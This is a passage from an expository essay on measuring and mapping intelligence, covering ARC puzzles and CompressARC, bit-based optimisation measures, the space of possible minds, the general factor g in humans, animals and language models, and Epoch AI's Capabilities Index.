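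Opus 5 may have had a similar advantage on version 3, since Anthropic developed it after the format became public. On Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC. It did worse than Opus 4.8 on one game that combined rules in an unfamiliar way. Ning thinks these results are consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on games similar to ARC's, but no one can tell from the Witness results what Anthropic used.

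The humans also brought the results of evolution and decades of experience with objects and games, which Chollet's formula would count too. The scores show that some models can now learn an unfamiliar game of this kind from very few actions, but not how efficiently the models acquired that ability. ARC Prize does not claim that Astra has general intelligence, and notes that the games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike much of the real world.

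### Solving ARC without pretraining

Liao and Gu (2025) introduced CompressARC in *ARC-AGI Without Pretraining*. For each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle, the system trains a new, randomly initialised neural network of only 76,000 parameters on that puzzle alone.

CompressARC applies the principle of minimum description length by searching for a short description that reproduces all of the puzzle's known grids. The description consists of an input to the network and a list of corrections to its output, and training adjusts the network and the input to make the total as short as possible. The missing answer needs no corrections because nothing specifies what it should be, so the network fills it in based on the pattern it has found in the other grids.

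One puzzle involves colouring boxes according to their position. After 50 steps of training, CompressARC had copied the lines between the boxes. By step 350 it was putting the right colours in the boxes on each side. Liao and Gu then found that it had stored the positions of the lines and a table matching colours to directions.

CompressARC solved 20% of the public evaluation puzzles, taking about 20 minutes on each. A more conventional network trained on the same data solved 0.75%. This is good evidence that compression can extract a general rule from two or three examples. Chollet had expected that choosing the simplest program that fits the examples would not generalise well, but a similar method was enough for at least a fifth of these puzzles.

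However, Liao and Gu built a lot of knowledge into CompressARC. They designed the network so that recolouring or rotating a puzzle makes no difference to how it works, and they used the public training puzzles to guide the design. This knowledge would count as priors in Chollet's formula. CompressARC needs very little experience partly because its designers had already learned some of what it needs to solve the puzzles.

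### Counting bits of optimisation

Learning can be seen as a search for a good program, and acting as a search for a good outcome. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, proposed a measure of the second kind of search. He ranks all possible outcomes by how much the agent prefers them, then takes the share that are at least as good as the one it achieved. The agent's optimisation power, in bits, is the number of times the full set must be halved to get down to that share. A share of 1/2 gives 1 bit, and a share of 1/1,024 gives 10.

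The same calculation works for ARC's games. In one game, random play wins the first level 1 time in 355, so winning it takes about 8.5 bits of optimisation. The foundation usually limits random play to 1 win in 10,000 on a level, or about 13.3 bits.

This measure puts very different goals on one scale, but the scale depends on how one counts the outcomes. Dividing one bad outcome into a thousand slightly different ones makes the good outcomes a smaller share of the total, so reaching them counts as more bits. One also has to know what the agent wants, because a rock would have enormous optimisation power if we assumed it preferred to stay exactly where it is.

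A single outcome may also be due to luck. In the Two Coins Game, with fair coins, an agent that always guesses two heads sometimes wins the full $1. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, avoids this problem by comparing policies instead of outcomes. Her measure of goal-directed intelligence is based on the probability that a randomly chosen policy does at least as well on average as the agent's. Suppose there are only three policies, always guessing 0, 1 or 2 heads, and each is equally likely. Guessing 0 or 2 earns an average of 25 cents a round, and guessing 1 earns 50. All three policies do at least as well as always guessing 2, which therefore scores 0 bits. Only one of the three does as well as always guessing 1, which therefore scores log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits.

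For a given goal and set of beliefs about the environment, Kosoy's measure ranks agents by their average results. It also indicates how hard those results are to match. The number of bits depends on how one draws the random policies. Kosoy favours policies with short programs, so the number again depends on the choice of reference machine.

### Charging for the search

Neither measure accounts for how long the agent searched. A lock with four wheels of ten digits has 10,000 possible codes, so opening it scores 13.3 bits whether a person takes a week or a minute. Yudkowsky recognised this and reserved the word "intelligence" for optimisation that is efficient as well as powerful.

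Robert Chis-Ciure and Michael Levin (2025) designed a measure of intelligence for living things, including very simple ones, based on the resources a search uses. They divide the resources used by a blind search by those used by the agent's search, then take the base-10 logarithm. Each additional point therefore means a tenfold reduction in the resources the agent uses relative to a blind search.

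Someone who tries codes at random needs 10,000 attempts on average to open the lock. If each wheel clicks when it reaches the right digit, a person who listens can set the wheels one at a time. That takes an average of 5.5 attempts per wheel, or 22 in total, and gives a score of log₁₀ (10,000/22), or about 2.7. Hochberg (2024), in *A Theory of Intelligences*, would describe this as a combination of planning, which splits the goal into subgoals, and solving, which achieves each one. Most of the reduction in attempts comes from splitting the goal, which is possible only because the lock clicks. The score therefore reflects both how much structure the problem has and how well the agent uses it.

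### Choosing the weakest rule

In *Computational Dualism and Objective Superintelligence*, Bennett (2023) measures a learner by how little it assumes beyond what the examples require. A rule is weaker if it excludes fewer possibilities, and Bennett's ideal learner adopts the weakest rule that gives the right results on the examples.

Suppose there are eight blocks, one for each combination of red or blue, small or large, and cube or ball. The learner sees only the small blocks and finds that the red ones are acceptable and the blue ones are not, which is consistent with three rules.

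| Rule | Blocks it accepts |
|---|---|
| Accept small red blocks | 2 |
| Accept red blocks | 4 |
| Accept everything except small blue blocks | 6 |

Someone following Occam's razor would probably choose "accept red blocks", which is the shortest rule. Bennett's learner would choose the last rule, which is longer but weaker. Bennett argues for choosing by weakness because it depends only on what a rule allows, whereas length depends on the language the rule is written in. This dependence on language also undermines AIXI's claim to be optimal. He claims that if all tasks are equally likely, no other way of choosing between the rules learns from fewer examples.

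This claim is surprising, because the no-free-lunch theorems imply that no rule has an advantage on the large blocks if every way of labelling them is equally likely. Both results can hold only if treating Bennett's tasks as equally likely favours some labellings over others. His definition of a task would then play the same role as the weights in universal intelligence.

Bennett's weakest rule can also depend on language, because his agents describe the world in a finite vocabulary determined by their bodies or hardware. An agent that could distinguish ten shades of red would have more red blocks to count, so the weakest rule could change. Bennett accepts this and makes his claim only for agents that share a vocabulary.

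### Ranking one pair

Two learners practise a type of puzzle with 1,024 possible answers, each worth a different amount. The quick learner has practised on ten puzzles and the slow learner on ten million. On each new puzzle, the quick learner checks 16 answers and always ends up with the 16th best of the 1,024, while the slow learner checks 4 and always ends up with the best.

For Chollet's measure, suppose the skill threshold is finding one of the best 16 answers and the other quantities are the same as in the game above. For Kosoy's measure, suppose there is a single puzzle and each random policy picks one answer, with all answers equally likely. A blind search then takes an average of 64 attempts to find one of the best 16. For Bennett's measure, suppose both learners' rules fit the ten examples the quick learner saw, but the quick learner's rule allows 500 cases and the slow learner's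 allows only 50.

| Measure | Quick learner | Slow learner |
|---|---|---|
| Chollet's intelligence | 0.4 | about 0.004 |
| Optimisation power | 6 bits | 10 bits |
| Kosoy's goal-directed intelligence | 6 bits | 10 bits |
| Search efficiency, ignoring practice | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Search efficiency, with each practice puzzle as one attempt | 0.4 | −5.2 |
| Weakness of the rule | 500 | 50 |

The slow learner scores higher on optimisation power, on Kosoy's measure, and, if its practice isn't counted, on search efficiency, while the quick learner scores higher on the other measures. Some of these rankings depend on how a measure is set up. For example, if Chollet's threshold were the single best answer, the quick learner would never reach it and would score zero. If Kosoy's goal included every answer over a lifetime of a thousand puzzles, the quick learner would probably score higher, because the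 slow learner would still be close to guessing at the end.

The slow learner is the better choice for solving another million of these puzzles, while the quick one is better for learning a new kind of puzzle from only ten examples.

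## What the space of possible minds is

A theory of intelligence doesn't have to rank agents. It could instead map them, showing which minds resemble each other and which possible minds have never existed. Researchers often call such a map the space of possible minds, but a collection of minds is only a space if it has some structure. A full account would include:

- a rule of membership, which determines what counts as a mind
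- a distance, which gives how different two minds are
- an account of continuity, meaning whether one mind can turn into another by small steps or only by jumps
- a measure, which gives how much of the space has some property, such as the ability to use language.

An octopus, an ant colony and a language model are useful test cases for deciding what belongs in the space of possible minds. The ant colony is hard to classify because it can organise a search for food that no single ant could plan, so it is unclear whether the mind would be the colony or each ant.

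Distance between minds is also hard to define, because it depends on how much each trait counts. Suppose someone scores an octopus, an ant colony and a language model from 0 to 10 on their use of language and on how widely they are spread over separate units. The octopus gets 0 and 0, the colony gets 0 and 10, and the language model, which runs as many copies at once, gets 10 and 8. The straight-line distance from the colony is 10 to the octopus and about 10.2 to the language model, so the colony is slightly closer to the octopus. If the second trait counts double, these distances become 20 and about 10.8, and the colony is closer to the language model, though only the weighting has changed.

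### Sloman's discontinuities

In *The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds* (1984), the philosopher Aaron Sloman wanted researchers to stop dividing the universe into minds and non-minds and to study the similarities and differences among "behaving systems". According to *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014), Sloman wanted one kind of study to survey what different minds can do and another to try to explain these abilities by examining virtual machines, which are defined by how they work, regardless of the hardware they run on.

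Sloman expected the space to contain many discontinuities. For example, a creature that acts on every urge immediately has nowhere to store a goal for later, so it would need a new part in its design before it could postpone one. But there is no obvious reason to pick any one of these discontinuities as the point where minds begin.

Sloman's later paper *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* also called for studying niches, the sets of requirements that different minds meet. For example, an octopus has to hunt and hide with a soft body, while a language model has to continue a text. Sloman says a lot about continuity but doesn't define a distance or a measure on the space of minds, and he deliberately leaves open which systems belong in it.

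Yampolskiy also quotes Ivan Havel's proposal for a space with one axis for every conceivable ability. Each intelligence is a point, and those further from the origin have more of the abilities. The proposal doesn't settle how to measure the distance between two minds, because Havel allows axes that record only an order, or only yes or no. The distance would also depend on how finely someone divides up the abilities. For example, two minds that differ only by 1 on a single axis for spatial memory are 1 apart. If someone replaces that axis with ten, for ten kinds of spatial memory, and the minds differ by 1 on each, they are about 3.2 apart.

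### Minds as programs

Yampolskiy's own, more formal proposal treats every mind as a program. He argues that if minds are physical, accurate software simulations of human and animal minds are possible. A program is a finite string of 0s and 1s, and each string corresponds to a whole number. The set of minds is therefore countable, so a numbered list could include all of them. The set is also infinite, with a smallest mind but no largest one. Yampolskiy illustrates this by imagining a mind whose favourite number is N, copying it, changing the copy's favourite number to N + 1, and repeating this forever.

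One way to list the possible minds would be to check each whole number and keep those that encode a mind. But by Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. Yampolskiy suggests limiting the time for each check, which would exclude any mind that took longer to identify.

We also learn very little about what minds are like from the proof that there are infinitely many of them. The favourite-number trick works on both a simulated octopus and a language model, provided that their memory can grow. There are then infinitely many of each, and neither is more common unless we define a measure on the space of minds.

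The proportion of whole numbers that are even depends on the order in which they are listed. Half are even in the usual order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6…, but only a third are even in the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4…, which has two odd numbers for every even one and still includes every whole number exactly once. Yampolskiy expects the study of minds to highlight the "inhumanity of most possible minds". The humans who have ever lived are a finite group within an infinite set, but "most" still needs a measure. Weighting programs by their length, as the universal prior does, would provide one, but the weights would depend on the choice of reference machine.

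The list also does not provide a useful measure of distance between programs. Changing one bit of a program can stop it from working, and two programs with almost no text in common can behave identically.

### Is every mind a program?

Yampolskiy's argument assumes that a simulation of a mind is itself a mind. This is plausible if having a mind means behaving intelligently, since a simulated chess player really plays chess. It is less clear that a simulated octopus would feel anything. *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* points out that there is no consensus on the minimal conditions that are sufficient for consciousness. Biological naturalists think consciousness depends on properties of living things. If they are right, and minds have to be conscious, the simulated octopus may not belong in the space of possible minds.

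Membership might also be a matter of degree. In *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith discusses the possibility of a very diffuse feeling that falls short of what people would usually call consciousness. A list that either includes or excludes each program cannot represent borderline cases.

Countability depends on the same premise. If two minds could differ only in the exact voltage of a neuron, there would be uncountably many minds, because there are uncountably many real numbers. Random noise probably swamps such tiny differences in a real brain, so a program may approximate one closely enough. But Legg and Hutter's framework includes agents that aren't programs, such as AIXI, which would not appear on Yampolskiy's list.

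### Claims about all minds

Eliezer Yudkowsky pictures the human race as a tiny dot on an enormous map of possible minds. He suggests that two AI designs might differ from each other more than a person differs from a petunia. In 2008 he used the size of the map to argue against generalising about minds. Even among minds that can be specified in a trillion bits or fewer, there are about 2 to the trillionth power possibilities. Each one is another chance for a claim about all minds to be false, and for a claim that at least one mind does something to be true.

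If each mind independently has a one-in-a-million chance of breaking some rule, the chance that ten million minds all obey it is only about 1 in 22,000. This calculation assumes that every mind has some chance of breaking the rule, which isn't true when the rule has been proved for all minds. For example, there is a proof that no program can predict every computable sequence, and it holds however many programs we consider.

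The argument shows that it is unsafe to generalise from the minds we know to all minds, which was Yudkowsky's main point. But I would not infer from the size of the space alone that claims about all minds are almost surely false.

Another objection is that most of the space of possible minds may never matter in practice. A commenter in MinibearRex's 2012 discussion thread *The Design Space of Minds in General* asked about the AIs that people could feasibly build in the near future, a much smaller set than all possible AIs. Training and evolution make some minds far more likely than others, and in effect provide the probability measure that a bare list of programs lacks. The question is then how narrow a region of the space they reach.

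### Do trained systems converge?

Some evidence comes from comparing neural networks. A network turns each input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that as models improve, their representations become more alike, even if the models differ in design, training data and type of input. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis and suggested that the models are approaching a shared statistical picture of reality.

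The individual numbers are hard to compare, so researchers often check which inputs each model places close together. Suppose one model's three nearest neighbours for "octopus" are squid, cuttlefish and crab, and another's are squid, cuttlefish and jellyfish. The models share two of the three neighbours. Another method, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among all the inputs. Two models can score high on one measure and low on the other. For example, they may agree on each input's nearest neighbours but disagree on how far apart the larger groups of inputs are.

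According to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), the evidence for convergence is "already overwhelming" and extends to the human brain, but researchers don't agree on what the representations are converging to. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) uses the hypothesis to predict that larger models, and those trained on a broader set of tasks, should match recordings of brain activity more closely. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) applies the hypothesis to systems that predict the results of actions.

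Much recent work disputes how far the convergence goes. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger and colleagues (2026) recalibrated the similarity scores. The overlap between nearest neighbours still grew with model size, but most of the growth in CKA, a global measure, disappeared. This suggests that only local neighbourhoods converge. In *From Plato to Aristotle*, Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) tested dozens of vision and language models and found a possible flaw in this conclusion. Researchers often compare many layers of two networks and keep the highest score, and calibrating that maximum can itself remove the growth. Shi and colleagues therefore consider global convergence an open question.

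More surprisingly, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) found that language models with random settings were more similar to each other than trained ones were, with a CKA similarity of 0.864 compared with 0.612. The models had between 1.5 and 72 billion parameters. The paper attributes the remaining similarity to shared architecture and data, and finds that it is concentrated in how models process their inputs and does not extend to how they reason. This is a good reason to compare trained models with untrained ones before attributing their similarity to the reality they represent. But it doesn't show that training creates no common structure, because trained models could be less similar overall and still share structure that untrained models lack.

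The shared structure may also come more from text than from the world. In *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026), three of the four models tested reliably grouped concepts related by topic, but only one reliably grouped synonyms written in very different words. We would expect this result if models mainly learn which words tend to occur together. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that sharing a statistical model of observations is weaker than sharing a representation of reality, and that what a representation is about may depend on the task it serves.

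These tests compare artificial networks with one another or with human brains. The results suggest that current training methods reach a fairly narrow region of the space of possible minds, at least in how models represent their inputs. They are much weaker evidence about an octopus, which never learned from human text or photographs, and no evidence about the minds that other training methods might produce.

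### Shanahan's map of consciousness

Murray Shanahan, a cognitive roboticist, maps the space of possible minds in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025), with human-likeness on one axis and capacity for consciousness on the other. A person would be high on both and a brick low on both. Shanahan calls entities that are conscious but extremely unlike us "conscious exotica". The space also has a "void of inscrutability", where entities are so strange that our ways of talking about consciousness no longer apply.

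An octopus would probably be well below a human in human-likeness but still have a considerable capacity for consciousness. An ant colony would be even less human-like, and its capacity for consciousness is hard to judge. A language model is close to humans if human-likeness means conversation, but far from them if it means having a body and a continuous stream of experience. Shanahan treats language models as exotic despite their human-like behaviour.

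It is also unclear whether the point for a language model would represent the trained model, the process running in a data centre, or a single conversation. In the film *Her*, the AI Samantha is holding 8,316 other conversations at once and knows about all of them. But instances of today's models have no access to each other's memories, and anyone with a transcript can copy it, edit it or merge it with another. Shanahan thinks people can legitimately use "I" for either the model or the conversation, depending on the context, so the number of points is partly a matter of choice.

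The consciousness axis also has problems. In an earlier talk, *The Space of Possible Minds* (2018), Shanahan suggested that an AI might be aware of its surroundings but unable to suffer. If an entity can have some aspects of consciousness without others, a single axis cannot represent them all. Shanahan, who is influenced by Wittgenstein, also doubts that there must always be a fact about whether an exotic entity is conscious. If he is right, some entities have no definite position on the axis.

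Human-likeness gives a kind of distance from humans, but not between other minds. An octopus and an ant colony could be equally far from us and still have little in common. The map therefore keeps humans at the centre, which the Copernican view of minds was meant to avoid.

### Three cognition spaces

The most detailed map is in *Cognition spaces* (2026), by Solé, Seoane, the biologist Michael Levin and colleagues. They define cognition as a graded capacity to sense, process and act on information. They borrow their method from biologists who study the diversity of life without first agreeing on a definition of life. Solé and colleagues choose a few important dimensions, place many known systems along them, and see where the systems cluster. They draw three spaces this way.

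| Space | Axes | Some of its occupants |
|---|---|---|
| Basal | Spatial, computational and developmental complexity | Bacteria, slime moulds, lab-grown organoids, the immune system |
| Neural | Agency, interaction between agents, computational complexity | Insect colonies, fish schools, humans, robots |
| Human–AI | Complexity of the AI, human control, depth of exchange | People using ELIZA, companion robots or language models |

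The basal space is mainly for systems without neurons. It also includes xenobots, small living machines built from animal cells. One of its best-known examples is the slime mould *Physarum*, which grows a network of tubes between sources of food. Solé and colleagues model the energy needed to move fluid through each tube as ½ × L/D × Q², where L is the tube's length, D its conductivity and Q the flow. Suppose two tubes with a conductivity of 1 connect the same two points, one of length 1 and the other of length 3, and must together carry a flow of 4. Splitting the flow equally takes 2 + 6 = 8 units of energy. Sending 3 through the short tube and 1 through the long one takes 4.5 + 1.5 = 6, which is the minimum. The mould also strengthens the tubes that carry more flow, so it comes to favour the short route.

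The mould doesn't calculate any of this, and in a laboratory maze an experimenter has laid out the possible routes. Solé and colleagues therefore count the mould and its maze together as a hybrid system. This makes it harder to decide what belongs in the space of possible minds, because the candidate is no longer just an organism.

In the neural space, ant colonies combine simple individuals with dense interaction. Honeybee colonies have more agency, because individual bees learn and remember more. An octopus is mostly solitary, so it would be low on interaction. Artificial systems, such as language models, tend to have high computational complexity but low agency, and a large gap separates them from living things on the agency axis.

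Agency here means a system's ability to keep itself going. Solé and colleagues define a viability function, V, which measures how far the system is from breakdown, and add up its expected value over time to get J. Agency is then the sensitivity of J to the system's policy, π:

A = |∂J/∂π|

As a rough illustration, suppose an octopus has an expected total viability of 90 if it hides from a shark and 10 if it doesn't, so its choice makes a difference of 80. A chess program's computer keeps running whether the program wins or loses, so the program's choice of moves makes no difference to its viability.

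This is why artificial systems score so low on the agency axis, since people can pause, copy and restart them without loss. But the axis describes a system's circumstances as well as its mind. If the owner of the chess program decided to delete it after its next defeat, its agency would rise sharply without any change to its code.

Each point in the human–AI space is a partnership. In *instrumental* hybrids, such as a person with a robot vacuum cleaner, the human makes the decisions. In *cooperative* hybrids, such as a person working with a language model, both sides contribute complex abilities. In *integrated* hybrids, the human and the machine are so tightly coupled that perception and decisions are spread across both. Solé and colleagues use the term "humanbot" for an integrated hybrid in which the human has lost control, such as an isolated person who becomes over-attached to a chatbot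 that always agrees with them.

Solé and colleagues define one axis of this space in two ways. The main text uses human control, but the diagram's caption uses human cognitive complexity. The difference matters for the humanbot because they stress that a very capable person can also lose control, which would change that person's position only if the axis measures control.

### Impossible or unvisited?

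All three spaces have large empty regions. Solé and colleagues say that those in the basal space represent forms of cognition that neither evolution nor engineers have produced so far, rather than impossible ones. Elsewhere they say the gaps in all three spaces reflect deep constraints and trade-offs. Both explanations could be right, for different gaps, but we can't tell from the map alone which applies where.

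It can't show how big the gaps are either, because Solé and colleagues place systems only relative to each other and say that the spaces are not metric. The axes are in effect ordinal scales, which only rank systems. No system lies between two neighbours in a ranking, so a gap along one axis means little. A missing combination of traits is more informative, because it stays missing however the axes are stretched.

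A combination of traits may be missing only because nobody has tried it or looked for it. The part of the human–AI space with complex AI and rich conversation was largely empty until language models arrived. Octopuses have large nervous systems, but they mostly live alone and many die within a year or two. Someone who studied only mammals and birds might conclude that a large brain requires a long life and a complicated social world.

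Evidence for a constraint is stronger when someone can identify what goes wrong. Genetic engineers, for example, usually design new circuits to avoid interfering with a cell's core functions, because an added component can trigger unexpected and even lethal reactions. This helps explain why some engineered forms of basal cognition are missing, though the limit may be in present engineering methods rather than in what cells could do.

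Solé and colleagues think hybrids are the best way to explore the empty regions. In one experiment, researchers gave robots the cues that insects use to recognise one another, then put them into groups of insects. The mixed groups reached collective decisions in the same way as all-insect groups, and the robots could influence the outcome even when in the minority. Building such a system proves that its region of the space is reachable, but a failed attempt proves much less unless it also reveals which physical law or trade-off caused the failure.

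## Whether one number can rank minds

Suppose two minds take tests of two abilities, each marked out of 10. The first mind scores 9 and 3, and the second scores 3 and 9. Each does better on one test, so the scores alone give only a partial order, which leaves these two minds unranked. Anyone who wants a single ranking has to choose how much each ability counts. If the abilities count equally, both minds average 6. If the first ability counts for 60%, the first mind averages 6.6 and the second averages 5.4. If it counts for 40%, those averages are reversed.

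The ranking also depends on how we combine the scores. A third mind that scores 6 and 5 has the lowest simple average, 5.5. But it ranks first if we multiply each mind's scores, with 30 to the others' 27, or if we judge each mind by its weaker ability, with 5 to the others' 3.

Whether one number can rank minds depends partly on how strongly abilities are correlated among the minds being compared. If the correlation is strong, the same minds come out ahead on most abilities and most reasonable weights give a similar order, so these choices matter less. If two abilities are unrelated, one of two randomly chosen minds is better at both about half the time. With ten unrelated abilities, one mind is better at all ten in only about 1 pair in 512.

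### The general factor in humans

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that schoolchildren who did well in one subject tended to do well in others. Psychologists have since found the same pattern in nearly every kind of mental test. Spearman proposed that a single general factor, g, contributes to all of them, alongside an ability specific to each.

Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of Spearman's work, estimates each test's loading, which is how strongly the test correlates with g. If two tests have only g in common, the correlation between them is the product of their loadings, so tests with loadings of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 have correlations of 0.56, 0.48 and 0.42. Researchers observe only the correlations and calculate the loadings from them. For example, 0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42 = 0.64, which is the square of the first loading. A loading's square is the share of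 the variance (the spread in people's scores) that g accounts for, so g accounts for 64%, 49% and 36% of the variance on the three tests, or about half overall.

In typical sets of human tests, the general factor, g, accounts for about 40 to 50% of the variance in scores. If g accounts for half the variance on a test, and both g and the scores follow a bell curve, the person with the higher g gets the higher score in only about 75% of pairs. John Carroll, who reanalysed more than 460 sets of test scores in 1993, placed g at the top of a hierarchy, with broad abilities such as memory below it and narrower ones below those.

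### Correlation without a single cause

Factor analysis can find a general factor even when it has no single cause. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed how in 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 independent elements, which he called bonds, and people differ in the strength of each. One test draws on 64 of the bonds, another on 49 and a third on 36, all picked at random. The first two tests will share about 31.4 bonds on average. Their correlation is the number they share divided by the square root of 64 × 49, or 31.4/56 ≈ 0.56. The other two correlations are 0.48 and 0.42. These are the same three correlations as before, so factor analysis would give the same g, even though 100 unrelated causes produced them.

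In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation, called mutualism, in which abilities start out independent and help each other grow. A larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason, and better reasoning makes it easier to work out what new words mean. Suppose each of these two abilities ends up at its own natural limit plus half the level of the other. A child whose natural limits are both 4 ends up at 8 in both abilities. If the vocabulary limit is 10 instead, vocabulary ends up at 16 and reasoning rises to 12. If the limits are unrelated and equally variable across children, the final abilities correlate at 0.8.

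All three explanations fit the correlations, so we can't use them to determine which explanation is right. This may not matter much for ranking people. It matters more for other minds, because a machine need not be built from the same bonds or develop the way a child does.

### A factor belongs to a population

The general factor describes how members of a population differ. An ability that everyone has to the same degree contributes nothing to it, however important. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, points out that "general intelligence" in psychology refers to correlations between abilities and not simply to the number of abilities. If everyone in a population answered every test question correctly, there would be no correlations and therefore no general factor.

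A factor that ranks the members of two populations separately may also fail to rank them together. Suppose three humans score (2, 8), (3, 9) and (4, 10) on two abilities, and three machines score (8, 2), (9, 3) and (10, 4). Within each group, whoever is better at one ability is better at the other, and the correlation is 1. If we pool all six, the correlation is about −0.86. The two minds from the beginning, (3, 9) and (9, 3), are among these six, and the strong general factor in each group still doesn't determine which of them is more intelligent.

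### Animals

Biologists have looked for a general factor by giving many animals of one species the same set of tasks. In 2003 Louis Matzel and colleagues tested 56 mice on five learning tasks and found a factor that accounted for 38% of the variance. Judith Burkart and colleagues reviewed such studies in 2017 and concluded that the results were consistent with general intelligence in rodents and primates. They also warned that nobody had properly validated the statistical factor as a measure of intelligence, particularly in primates.

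Later work is less encouraging. In 2020 Marc-Antoine Poirier and colleagues combined 555 correlations between animals' scores on different cognitive tasks and found an average of only about 0.19. This is compatible with results like Matzel's. The main component of five unrelated tasks accounts for at least 20% of the variance, because it can always track one of them, and an average correlation of 0.19 is enough to raise this to about 35%. A percentage close to that found in humans may therefore reflect how few tasks were used.

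Comparing species is a separate problem. In 2011 Simon Reader and colleagues counted published reports of innovation, social learning, tool use and similar behaviour in 62 primate species. Species with many reports of one behaviour tended to have many of the others, even after the team corrected for how much researchers had studied each species. This is closer to a ranking of different kinds of minds, but the study covered only primates, so it offers little basis for ranking an octopus.

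### Language models

In 2024 David Ilić and Gilles Gignac treated 591 language models as test-takers and analysed their scores on 12 benchmarks. They found that scores on different benchmarks were positively correlated, with a strong general factor and a narrower one for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models scored higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or achievement, meaning what the models have already been taught.

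Other researchers have found different numbers of factors. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts an earlier study by Ilić, which found one factor, with a study by Burnell and colleagues, which found three: reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. It attributes such disagreements mainly to changes in the AI systems available to test, and to benchmark sets too limited to represent the full range of cognitive tasks.

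*AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 4,000 models from a public leaderboard. It found that the structures people assume when reporting benchmark scores underestimate how strongly the benchmarks are related. It also found local dependence, meaning that scores on some questions are more closely related than the models' underlying abilities would explain. For example, two questions about the same paragraph could be locally dependent, because a model that misreads the paragraph is likely to get both wrong. Questions related in this way provide less information than the same number of independent questions.

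### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general capability. It combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Nobody has run every model on every benchmark, so the index relies on overlaps. If one model has taken an easy and a medium benchmark, and another has taken the same medium benchmark and a hard one, the medium benchmark links their results.

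*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) introduced the approach, which resembles a method that educational testers use to compare students who sat different exams. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI). D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope, which determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all three quantities together from the benchmark scores, without using release dates or computing power. It then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150.

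The table gives Epoch AI's figures for two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

| Capability | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 145 | 49% | 48% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |

Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). The formula predicts that a model at that level would score about 91% on WeirdML and 99.8% on ARC-AGI, so ARC-AGI could hardly distinguish it from a better model.

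Earlier that month Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which gives a range of plausible values for each score. Álvarez and Barry (2026) say in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change provides better-justified estimates of uncertainty. The new model cannot handle benchmark scores of exactly 100%, so Epoch AI lowers them to 99.9%. Tim H (2026) objects in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this choice affects the results. That is plausible under the formula, where a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI corresponds to a capability about 33 points above the benchmark's difficulty, while 99% corresponds to only 22 points above.

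Epoch AI says that, in theory, a rise in ECI from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. This depends on how one writes the formula. Someone could define a new scale on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 1 and the score doubles with every 10 ECI points, so that GPT-5 scores 4 and a model with an ECI of 170 scores 16. With a suitably rewritten formula, the new scale would predict exactly the same benchmark scores and rank the models in the same order. But the gap between GPT-5 and the 170 model would be four times the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, while on the ECI the two gaps are equal. The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes this criticism of both ECI and IQ.

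### What one dimension leaves out

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the scores behind the index to see how much a single dimension captures. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures the most variance between models, then further sums that capture what remains. The first component accounted for about half the variance. Its main weights were all positive and fairly even, from 0.30 for a set of graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems.

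The second component was barely larger than random data would be expected to produce. It gave positive weight to tasks where a model acts as an agent, such as operating a computer, and negative weight to vision and advanced mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all Anthropic's Claude models, so Epoch AI named it "Claudiness".

Many scores were missing, and Epoch AI filled each gap using the five most similar cases. This method is standard, but it may make the data look more orderly than complete scores would.

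Epoch AI also calculates versions of the index for mathematics and software engineering. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 does as well on mathematics as expected of a model with a general score of 160. According to Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026), Claude models scored above their general level in software engineering across most generations. Their weakness in mathematics may be fading, since Opus 4.6 and 4.7 both scored within a point of their general level in that subject. If one company can shrink such a difference within a few releases, the difference probably reflects the company's priorities more than any fixed structure of intelligence.

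### Could training explain the correlation?

Epoch AI gives two possible reasons why benchmark scores rise together. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it raises scores on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do many things.

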